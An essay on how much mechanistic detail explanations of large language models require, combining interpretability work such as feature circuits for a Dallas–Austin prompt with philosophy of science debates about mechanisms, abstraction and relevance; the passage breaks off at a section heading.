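# How Much Mechanistic Detail an Explanation of a Large AI Model Needs

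## What can be explained about a neural network, and what counts as detail

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Engineers write the program's outline and a training procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a body of example data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained this way. Their developers can inspect every number and still not know how a model arrives at a given answer. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how models arrive at their answers, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that looks for explanations in the network's internal parts and the causal steps that connect them.

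Researchers disagree about how much mechanistic detail an explanation needs. Mechanistic detail is information about a model's internal parts, what each does, and how they interact to produce the target behaviour, which is the exact thing about the model that someone wants explained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one camp that wants a complete causal account of what a model computes and another that is content with whatever partial understanding helps to monitor or correct the model now.

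### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A large model has billions of weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so it changes with the prompt.

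Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If h stands for the contents of the stream as they enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the contents on the way out are

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′), where h′ = h + Attn(h).

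Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns the available positions shares of attention that add up to one, then adds the average of their contents, weighted by those shares, to the stream. Information about a city named early in a sentence can reach the last word this way. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer's function turns negative values into zero). Another set of weights carries the results back into the stream. Because layers only add to the stream, its final contents are the sum of the encoded input and the contributions of all the heads and blocks, and a researcher can ask how much each one contributed.

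A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers increasingly use features rather than neurons as the unit of explanation. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, such as the fact that a text concerns Texas. The pattern that encodes it may spread across many neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain with some justice that the literature uses "feature" for both the property and the pattern. Finding that a model represents Texas is different from finding which pattern of activity represents it.

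A circuit is a set of connected heads, blocks or features that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is real through interventions, in which they change an internal activation and observe the effect on later activations or the output. They may delete the activation, strengthen it, or replace it with one recorded on another prompt. Without an intervention, they know only that an activation accompanies an answer, not that the answer depends on it. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, the model completed a sentence about Dallas with "Sacramento".

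### Five explanations of one answer

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" if nobody intervenes. Explaining even this small behaviour requires specifying what alternative answer is being compared with Austin. The explanation has to mention Texas if the alternative is Sacramento, and capitals if it is Houston. At least five kinds of explanation are available.

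The shortest explanation is a behavioural rule, such as that the model names the right capital when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing some US city. Anyone can test this rule on other cities without access to the model's internals. The rule doesn't specify how the model finds the answer. It may have memorised a similar sentence in training, or it may work out the state and then the capital. The outputs are identical whenever both methods succeed.

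A training story explains where the answer came from. The training text linked Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make such text more probable. Researchers can make such a story quite exact with methods that estimate which documents most influenced an output. Barez and colleagues still do not count these methods as mechanistic analysis, because they trace the behaviour to the data without describing the computation in between. The story would fit equally well whether the model had memorised a sentence or inferred the answer in two steps.

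A two-step algorithm describes the model's internal computation, but in little detail. According to this explanation, the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. This implies that the intermediate result, Texas, is represented somewhere in the activations and that the answer depends on it, but leaves open where it is represented.

A circuit of named features shows where in the network the algorithm runs. In the circuit Lindsey and colleagues describe, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming some capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both feed features that favour the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operates alongside these two steps, so the algorithm above is correct but incomplete.

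Finally, there is the full list of weights and the rules for applying them. Running the model on this prompt produces a trace, a record of every operation from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the model gives this output for this input. They also think it is usually a bad explanation, neither concise nor illuminating. Interpretability research is needed because this explanation, though available for every network, is unsatisfying.

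### Four senses of detail

People use the word "detail" for at least four things, and these can change separately. The five explanations therefore have no single order from least to most detailed.

The grain of an explanation is the size of the parts it names, from whole layers down to single weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the Dallas study. The researchers wanted parts with one recognisable job each, and size was secondary. They chose features because whole components play many unrelated roles across different inputs, and single neurons often mix unrelated concepts. They then made the grain coarser by hand, sorting features with related meanings into groups such as "Texas".

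Coverage is the share of the causally relevant parts that an explanation includes. Even a short prompt can produce a graph of features with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their usual settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold but reduce the behaviour explained by only 20%, so most of the discarded nodes contributed little. Pruning does not change the grain, because the remaining parts are still features. At every setting, the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it explains what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why it moved.

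Precision is how closely an explanation's predictions must match what the model computes, on a stated measure. An explanation of the Dallas answer might need to predict the most probable word, the exact probability of "Austin", or every activation along the way. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, writes that "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and describes two unacceptable extremes. At the coarse end, statistics about runs of three or four words account for almost all of the improvement in prediction score between an untrained network and a large Llama model, yet they plainly do not explain the model. The score is a poor guide here because small differences near the top of its range separate crude models from good ones. At the fine end, an exact account would have to explain all the noise left by training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the choice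 of measure matters as much as the scale. For example, an explanation can predict the top word correctly every time and still be far off on its probability.

Scope is the range of inputs over which an explanation should hold. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers test on a whole dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single query. The Dallas circuit is of the second kind. To make the problem manageable, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, have considered narrowing the scope, either by studying toy networks with very simple inputs or by studying a full network only near one input.

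Narrowing an explanation's scope can also make it more precise. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features trained to imitate them, and the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied sample of prompts. For any single prompt, they can make the outputs match exactly by holding the attention patterns fixed and adding correction terms. These corrections work only for that prompt, and nobody can interpret them. The exact match also does not guarantee that the substitute is faithful, meaning that its causal steps match the model's as well as its outputs.

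| Explanation of "Austin" | Grain | Coverage | Precision | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule | no internal parts | none | the top answer | any US city |
| Training story | documents, no internal parts | none | that "Austin" is likely | facts the training text repeats |
| Two-step algorithm | two steps, not located | one route, without the shortcut | the top answer, and how it changes with the state | any US city, if the model always works this way |
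| Circuit of features | groups of features | a pruned set, without the causes of attention | rough effects of interventions | one prompt |
| Full list of weights | single weights | everything | exact | every input |

The circuit gives finer detail than the algorithm but has a much narrower scope. The behavioural rule has no mechanistic detail, yet it applies more widely than the circuit. The list of weights ranks highest in every column, which is a problem for the view that an explanation improves simply by containing more.

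### What "mechanistic" means

The word "mechanistic" only partly settles what an explanation should cover, because people use it in different ways. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and first used it publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the term then spread and identifies four uses. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms running from input to output through the network's intermediate representations. It excludes behavioural testing, which never looks at those representations, and purely descriptive work on the internals, such as showing that some activation tends to be high when a text mentions Texas. The broader technical sense covers any study of weights or activations.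 The other two uses are cultural. Some people mean work by the community that formed around Olah's programme and AI safety, whatever its methods, and others mean interpretability research in general.

The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" is the useful one for questions about detail, and Barez and colleagues adopt something close to it. They require that a study examine the model's internals and support causal claims through interventions. If a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read "Texas" from the activations, that shows only that the information is present. The work becomes mechanistic once the researcher alters the activity the probe identified and finds that the model's answer changes.

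Some researchers want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate this stricter definition with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what followed it. A mechanistic explanation would also have to show how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting one. Most early work in the field would not meet this definition, and it has not been widely adopted. The narrow technical definition sets no minimum for how much of the path an explanation must cover.

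A mechanistic explanation also doesn't have to be fine-grained. Mechanisms sit inside larger mechanisms, and Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is more mechanistic than the others. The two-step algorithm can therefore count as mechanistic if someone links its intermediate step to activations and tests it.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more demanding definition, in which a valid mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They define each term in one line in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025).

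A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the software around it. The network only produces probabilities for the next word. Other code picks the word, and may also run web searches or have the model write out its reasoning first. If a chatbot answered "Austin" after looking up Dallas online, an account of the search would be true and might be all the user wanted, but it would not be model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the restriction reflects how the field happened to develop. It also has a drawback, because in practice people deal with the whole system.

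An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to real things inside the model rather than convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because the aether does not exist. This criterion is the hardest to apply, because no direct test shows that a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely instead on an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it would be close to a miracle if the things it refers to did not exist. The argument is reasonable when the predictions are that good, but often they are not. The companion paper opens with a case in which two research teams gave apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model on the same task,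 and the mechanisms contradicted each other. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. If they are right, two different sets of parts could both be legitimate for different purposes, but this would not make two conflicting accounts both correct.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. It excludes correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks. It also excludes appeals to purpose, such as saying the model answers "Austin" because its developers wanted it to predict text well, and appeals to a general law, such as saying a metal rod expanded because metals expand when heated. A falsifiable explanation yields testable predictions. "The model understands geography" is not falsifiable if the person who offers it would keep it no matter what the model answered about Dallas.

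Of the five explanations, the behavioural rule and the training story fail the criteria because neither traces a causal chain through the network. The complete trace of the computation seems to pass, since its numbers are real, its chain is unbroken and its predictions are exact. The circuit may fail, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a chain with no unexplained gaps, and a circuit that takes the attention patterns for granted has a large one. Read literally, their definition includes the explanation they find unilluminating and might exclude the kind that researchers publish. It works better for identifying what kind of explanation one has than for judging whether it is detailed enough. They say the amount of detail needed depends on the purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system will want more precision than someone who wants to monitor a model or steer it roughly.

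Arguments about mechanistic detail often conflate three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether the target behaviour calls for any mechanism at all. The behavioural rule may be enough for a person who only wants to know whether the model gets state capitals right. The second is how much mechanism is necessary, if any is. Someone who suspects memorisation needs at least the two steps and a test of them, and may or may not need the individual features. A proper answer has to specify a grain, a coverage, a precision and a scope. The third is whether the requirement changes as tools improve and models grow. A fine-grained circuit takes less work to trace with better tools and probably more work in larger models, but this difference in effort does not by itself change what anyone needs to know about Dallas and Austin. The requirement could still change if new tools reveal better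 parts to describe or if larger models do the same task by different means.

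## Whether more detail makes an explanation better

Philosophers of science were arguing about how much mechanism an explanation needs well before anyone asked the same question about language models, and their favourite example was the nerve cell. An explanation can have too much detail as well as too little. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the Details Just Right*, follows the philosopher Brian Weatherson in calling this the "Goldilocks problem". The standing of most sciences depends on the solution, because if everything consists of fundamental physical things, then chemistry, biology and economics all leave details out. Anyone who thinks explanations from these sciences are sometimes better than a physicist's would be has to show how omitting detail can improve an explanation.

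### A summary, a sketch and a mechanism

The current dispute began with the "new mechanists", a group of philosophers who have argued since about 2000 that explaining something in biology usually means showing how its parts produce it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) asked which scientific models meet that standard. His test case was the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952.

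At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is some 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the cell's membrane briefly lets charged sodium and potassium atoms (ions) through, and the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current across the membrane as a sum of four parts:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − EK) + gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) + gL·(V − EL)

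V is the membrane voltage relative to its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each g is a maximum conductance, which is how easily an ion can cross when the membrane is fully open to it, and each E is the voltage at which that ion's net flow stops. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and they set how open the membrane is to potassium and sodium. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the impulse's shape, threshold and speed, and the short period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite.

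Craver argues that the equation alone does not explain the impulse, and Hodgkin and Huxley said much the same. They used two variables for sodium because two fitted the curves more easily than one. They also had a physical picture, in which m³h is the probability that three particles have moved into position and a fourth has stayed out of the way. But they wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the voltages equally well, so the good fit was not evidence for the particles.

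In Craver's terms, a model is merely phenomenal if it reproduces inputs and outputs without describing the mechanism behind them. Ptolemy's epicycles, for example, summarised the paths of the planets. A mechanism sketch names some of the parts but leaves gaps, often under verbs such as "activate", "encode" and "represent", which interpretability papers use constantly. The gaps do no harm as long as everyone remembers them. Hodgkin and Huxley's background knowledge, that nerve impulses come from changes in how easily ions cross the membrane, was a mechanism sketch. An adequate mechanistic model describes the real parts, what they do and how they are organised. Biologists had no such model of the nerve impulse until they worked out the ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close. Until about 1973, prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's annual meetings would ask anyone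 who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications.

Craver prefers mechanisms because someone who knows the mechanism can tell when a regularity will break down. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli, a few chimpanzees learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube from the end that kept it away from a trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept avoiding the trap.

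In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned the distinction into a requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes in full. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. In 1952 the variables m and h did not meet the first of these conditions, because nobody knew of anything in the membrane that they represented. Parts of the equations later turned out to match features of real channels, though Craver considers the match imperfect and a matter of luck.

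### The charge against the mechanists

Craver also described an "ideally complete" model, one that includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Critics put this ideal together with the mapping requirement and concluded that mechanists must think more detail is always better. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who is himself a mechanist, gave the thesis its usual form in 2013. The argument runs roughly as follows:

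1. A model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables and dependencies correspond to the parts and causal relations of the mechanism.
2. Each true detail that someone adds about the mechanism extends that correspondence.
3. So each added detail improves the explanation, and the best explanation would contain them all.
4. But scientists often judge the less detailed of two true models to be the better explanation, and for reasons other than convenience.
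5. So the mechanists are wrong about what makes an explanation good.

In 2014 Levy offered the Hodgkin–Huxley model itself as an example to support the fourth step. A nerve cell has many channels, each of which opens and shuts abruptly and independently of the others. Levy argued that the model deliberately averages over them, so that the smooth rise in conductance is the sum of many abrupt events. On this reading, the missing molecular detail is not a gap, because the model explains the cell's behaviour by showing that only the total matters. Levy and Bechtel had made a similar point about wiring diagrams, in which the same small pattern of connections can do the same job in very different biological systems.

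Robert Batterman and Collin Rice went further in the same year. One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and change direction by simple rules when they collide. Real fluids are very different, but averaging over many particles in the model gives the same flow as the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the motion of real fluids. Batterman and Rice argue that the flow is explained by a mathematical demonstration that the microscopic differences between fluids make no difference at large scales, not by a match between the model's parts and the fluid's.

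Their other example is R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species produce about as many sons as daughters. If one sex became rare, parents who produced more of it would have more grandchildren, which would push the population back towards balance. The argument doesn't mention any particular species' genes or matings. In the eighteenth century, well before Fisher's account, the physician John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. In principle, a physicist could trace the particles involved in each of those births, but Philip Kitcher has argued that this would not advance anyone's understanding, even if they could take it all in. If Kitcher is right, limited memory is not the only reason people prefer the evolutionary explanation.

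### Craver and Kaplan's reply

Mechanists answer that they never held the thesis. *Mechanisms in Science*, which Craver co-wrote, treats the mapping requirement as a minimum, under the slogan that some details are necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records Craver's other defence, that the 2006 paper already called ideally complete descriptions unwieldy and accepted that scientists omit details for good pragmatic reasons. That defence concedes much to the critics. If the reasons are only pragmatic, the complete description is still the best explanation, and people settle for less because they have to.

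Craver and Kaplan gave a stronger answer in their 2020 paper "Are More Details Better?". They argued that an explanation addresses a contrast, why P happened rather than P′, and that a factor is relevant if it makes a difference between those two outcomes. Which details are relevant therefore depends on the contrast. Suppose a neuron fires and its voltage peaks at +35 millivolts. If the question is why it fired rather than staying at rest, the opening of the sodium channels is relevant, but the exact concentration of sodium outside the cell is not, as long as there is plenty. If the question is why the voltage peaked at +35 rather than +20, the concentration is relevant.

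An explanation of P rather than P′ is then complete when it cites all the factors relevant to that contrast and only those. Craver and Kaplan call this Salmon-completeness, after Wesley Salmon, an earlier defender of causal explanation. They use it to replace the thesis they were accused of holding with a narrower one, that of two otherwise equal models, the one with more *relevant* detail explains more. An irrelevant detail adds nothing to an explanation, so the second step of the critics' argument fails. An incomplete model can still explain something, since otherwise no scientist would ever have explained anything. Craver and Kaplan agree that abstract models have other merits, such as being easier to calculate with or covering more cases, but they don't count these as explanatory.

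The reply works well for Levy's example. If the timing of individual channels makes no difference to whether the cell fires, a complete explanation of the firing leaves it out. The remaining disagreement over Hodgkin and Huxley is largely about which question their equation answers. Siegel and Craver (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish explaining an event by its causes from explaining a regularity by its underlying mechanism. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, pV = nRT, helps explain why the balloon popped, but not why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols. By the same reasoning, the Hodgkin–Huxley equation can explain why a cell fired when an experimenter injected current, but not why the membrane's conductance responds to voltage as it does.

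Siegel and Craver also require fairly little mechanism for a partial explanation. They consider the philosopher James Woodward's example of a simulated network that recovers a whole memory from a fragment. They accept that, if brains are organised in that way, the network partly explains memory retrieval, even if it captures only the organisation and no specific neural parts.

Batterman and Rice's fluid example is harder for a mechanist to account for. A mechanist can say that the question is why different fluids flow alike rather than differently, and that the relevant factors are the features they share, such as particles that affect only their neighbours and conserve momentum. The grid model has these features too. Batterman and Rice anticipated this answer and replied that a list of shared features does not show why everything else can be ignored. They have a point, because a proof that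 the other details are irrelevant is informative without describing any part of the fluid. *Mechanisms in Science* treats it as an open question whether such models are compatible with the mapping requirement.

### Do contrasts have mechanisms?

Appealing to contrasts also has problems. A neuron plausibly has a mechanism for firing, but it is odd to suppose that it has another for firing rather than resting, a third for peaking at +35 millivolts rather than +20, and so on for every possible contrast. The factors relevant to one contrast might not even add up to a working mechanism. A neuron can neither fire nor hold its resting voltage without an intact membrane, but an explanation of why it fires rather than rests would leave the membrane out, because both states require it.

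A sensible fix is to say that the neuron has one mechanism for firing, and that the contrast only determines which parts of it an explanation should cite. Those parts are whatever differs between the actual mechanism and the most similar one that would have produced the contrasting outcome, P′. This works when there is a single most similar alternative. But a neuron could have stayed at rest because a toxin blocked its sodium channels or because there was no sodium outside the cell, and it isn't obvious which is closer to what actually happened.

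### The pull towards smaller parts

Craver and Kaplan's definition works well for coverage but is less helpful for grain, the size of the parts. The sodium channels make a difference to whether the neuron fires. So does the segment of the channel protein that shifts when the voltage changes, because the channel would stay shut without it. The charged atoms in that segment also make a difference. If the complete explanation includes every relevant factor, it seems to go down to fundamental physics.

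Mechanists think an explanation improves when it describes the parts inside a black box, so they can't easily deny that it would improve again if it described what those parts are made of. Franklin-Hall (2016) calls this the stop problem in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*.

Bechtel favours the view that each level explains something different. Ion channels explain the nerve impulse, and protein structure explains the channels, so protein structure has no place in an explanation of the impulse. This fits the way biology textbooks are written. Franklin-Hall replies that someone who believes physics always explains best can accept the textbooks and say that they stop where they do because human minds are limited. We therefore can't tell from scientists' habits which side is right.

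Woodward's test for whether detail can be left out is conditional irrelevance. Smaller-scale facts are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if, once the larger-scale facts are fixed, no further variation in the smaller ones would change it. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, for example, sodium channels affect the voltage only through the conductance term gNa·m³h. If that conductance is fixed at each moment, it makes no difference which channels supply it or how their proteins move, so an explanation of the nerve impulse can stop at conductance without losing anything. The condition fails in very thin nerve fibres, where a few channels opening by chance can set off an impulse. Even where it holds, it shows only that the coarser explanation is as good as the finer one, not that it is better.

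In 2016, Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini made the stronger claim that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation abstracts, because it explains a general phenomenon. Biologists want to know how neurons fire in general, so their explanation has to identify the kinds of component, and the causal powers and relations among them, that produce firing in every case. A channel protein has a mass and an exact position, but it contributes to the impulse by opening at certain voltages and letting sodium through. An explanation filled with the particulars of one neuron would be false of others. On this view, abstraction is needed to identify the mechanism itself, rather than to make the explanation easier for the reader.

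This seems right for general phenomena. An explanation that covers a wider range of cases can include less detail, because fewer particulars hold in all of them. But this gives less reason to avoid explaining things in terms of ever smaller parts. All sodium channels of one type share much of their molecular structure, so a general explanation could describe them at quite a fine scale before reaching details that vary.

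### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall's main complaint is that the mechanists have no rule for choosing the parts or the level. The example is a neuron that releases a chemical signal at one end when it receives one at the other. The textbook account describes this process in terms of receptors, channels and ions. Franklin-Hall compares it with three bad explanations, each of which is true and describes organised parts that change over time.

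The first bad explanation of the neuron's output cites a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the incoming signal and so is correlated with the output without causing it. Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. This causal chain is real, but the division into chunks is silly. The last bad explanation describes every atom in the neuron.

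Quarter-neurons pass Craver's test for a genuine component, which should exclude such chunks. The test counts something as a component if changing it can change the behaviour of the whole, and if setting the whole in motion can change the behaviour of the component. Interfering with a quarter-neuron can change the neuron's output, and stimulating the neuron makes each quarter respond. Quarter-neurons also qualify under a later version of the idea, in which Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich treat components as causal links between the mechanism's input and its output.

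Mechanists could use the parts that working scientists already recognise. Franklin-Hall thinks this gives up on the problem, since it amounts to saying that good explanations are whatever competent scientists offer. The same problem affects the advice to explain things one level down, because nobody can identify the next level without first knowing which parts are genuine. Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account is incomplete, not that it is wrong. This gap matters more for artificial networks than for neurons, because biologists at least have an agreed list of parts.

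### Scarlet, red or coloured

The best-known attempt at a rule is proportionality, which Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target was scarlet, red and coloured, and each of these properties is a candidate for the cause.

According to Yablo, a cause should be specific enough to produce the effect, and no more. If the target had been red but not scarlet (crimson, say), the pigeon would still have pecked, so "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference. If it had been coloured but not red, the pigeon would have ignored it, so "coloured" leaves out something that mattered. Only "red" avoids both problems. Yablo says that red "screens off" scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a red target even if it had not been scarlet.

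Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that "red" is the better explanation because it is more informative, not because it omits detail. "If the target is red, the pigeon pecks" covers crimson as well as scarlet, so it is more informative than "if the target is scarlet, the pigeon pecks". Removing a detail from the "if" part of a conditional makes the whole conditional stronger. On this view, preferring informative explanations does not conflict with preferring abstract ones.

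Proportionality gets the simple case right but has trouble with slightly harder ones. Comparing "scarlet" with "red" is an unfair test of detail, because "scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon wouldn't peck at crimson. A long table that lists every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it is much more detailed than "red" but isn't misleading. Proportionality only counts against misleading detail, so it gives no reason to reject the table, however tedious it is.

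The rule can also favour explanations that are too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles its chin. Then "the target was red or someone tickled the pigeon's chin" is enough for pecking and is less specific than "the target was red", so by Yablo's reasoning it seems to be the better cause, though it is plainly a worse explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, turns this into a dilemma for Woodward's theory, on which explanations describe how an effect would change if someone intervened on its cause. If an explanation may compare any two alternatives, "scarlet rather than blue" is as good as "red rather than not red", because switching from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the higher level. If the alternatives have to cover every possibility, the theory favours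 causes that combine unrelated conditions, like the one about the chin.

Yablo's own version excludes mixed properties like red-or-tickled by comparing only properties from the same family. Scarlet is a way of being red, and red is a way of being coloured, but red is not a way of being red-or-tickled in the same sense. The restriction is reasonable, but someone must decide which properties form a family before the rule can choose among them, which is close to the problem of the quarter-neurons.

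The right answer also depends on which effect we are explaining. If the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, and someone asks why it pecked so hard, "scarlet" is the right answer. If it turns its head towards anything coloured but ignores grey, "coloured" explains why it looked. Each of the three answers is right for some question, and we can use proportionality to choose between them only once we have fixed the question.

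### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that irrelevant detail never improves an explanation. Craver and Kaplan use the word "only" in their definition to exclude it, and their critics' examples all involve details that make no difference. Irrelevant detail can also mislead. Someone told that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet may wrongly expect it to ignore crimson.

They also more or less agree that relevance depends on the question. But Craver insists that once the question is fixed, whether a detail bears on it is an objective fact, so being interested in the membrane's vibration doesn't make it relevant to the neuron's output.

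Philosophers agree less about abstraction than they seem to. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, finds that those who praise abstract explanations have four different kinds of abstractness in mind, so they may be praising different things. Nobody has produced a general rule for dividing a system into parts, either. Conditional irrelevance is still useful without one, because researchers can test it on any proposed division. For the language model that answered "Austin", a researcher could hold fixed the activity that represents Texas, vary the finer activity that makes it up, and see whether the answer changes.

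## Which questions about a model need its mechanism

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about detail accept that what counts as relevant depends on the question, and people ask very different questions about AI models. A company choosing a chatbot for its help desk wants to know how it will answer common customer questions. The developers may want to know why training made it so apologetic, or what procedure it follows when it adds up an invoice. If the chatbot refunds someone who wasn't owed any money, an investigator will ask what caused that particular action. Anyone thinking of giving it wider powers will want to know whether it will behave well in untested situations. Some of these questions can be answered without any information about the model's internals, and some of the others need only a little.

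### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the best-known way of separating such questions in 1982. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) summarises his view that fully understanding an information-processing system requires analysis at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the problem and what procedure it uses. The implementational level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure. For a pocket calculator, these might be addition, carrying digits in binary, and transistors.

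The scheme appeals to people who want to leave mechanism out, because work at one level can proceed without the others. Keller and Eisenmann recount that early cognitive scientists thought neuroscience was premature while nobody knew which algorithms the neurons implemented. By the same reasoning, it is premature to study a model's weights before knowing which algorithms they implement. But those cognitive scientists also thought that studying behaviour alone was not enough.

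Keller and Eisenmann point out that people still can't predict many of a language model's abilities from its objective, training data and architecture. This is true even though all three levels seem to be known already, since engineers understand the chips, the software specifies every multiplication, and the developers chose the training objective. Prediction is hard partly because the objective specifies what training rewarded, which may differ from the problem the network learned to solve. The rules for multiplying are the same for every network of that design. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign the weights and multiplications to the implementational level, and look for explanations at the two levels above.

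So Marr's levels give a good reason to leave out the hardware and most of the individual weights, but no reason to leave out the algorithm. They also don't determine how much detail a description of the algorithm needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want it to be "runnable", meaning detailed enough for a programmer to turn into working code. The two-step explanation of "Austin" passes this test if the programmer is allowed to look up states and capitals in a table.

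### What behaviour and training can explain

A rule and an error rate are enough to say what a model will do on familiar inputs. If a help-desk chatbot gets 20 answers wrong in a random sample of 1,000 past queries, its error rate on similar queries is about 2%, give or take a percentage point, and a diagram of its circuits would not improve that estimate.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting a model is a kind of behavioural science. They distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for the wording that scores best, from prompt science, which varies prompts in a controlled way to test a claim. One such claim, which could have turned out false, was that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's answers to maths problems. Another study showed that GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet,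 but had trouble encoding text with it. Experimenters also have an advantage over psychologists because they can repeat a trial on the same subject with one word changed.

Prompting can help decide between rival explanations of a failure. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over whether language models can keep track of what people believe. In one standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could do this, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, the model failed to take into account that the person could see the popcorn. It may not have represented beliefs at all, or it may not have connected transparency with being able to see inside. Pi and colleagues later spelled out such connections in the prompt, which required no access to the model's activations. Many of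 the errors disappeared, which favours the second explanation.

Explaining why training produced a behaviour also doesn't require describing the model's internal parts. An adequate explanation identifies the data or rewards responsible and describes what the model would have done without them. The decisive experiment is to retrain the model with only those data or rewards changed, which is expensive for a large model. A rough answer is often good enough. For example, a developer who wants a model to apologise less mainly needs to know which stage of training to change.

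The fact that a model was trained only to predict the next word does not show that it only recombines patterns it has memorised. Keller and Eisenmann rightly reject this inference, which some people use to dismiss every other kind of explanation. The training objective determines which outputs score well, but many different procedures can produce those outputs. A network that can do sums will predict the next number in an unfamiliar arithmetic book better than one that has memorised old examples. Whether a particular model has memorised something is a separate question, which researchers can often test with new material. When critics suspected that GPT-4 had seen the standard belief tests during training, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones for a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

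### The argument from complex systems

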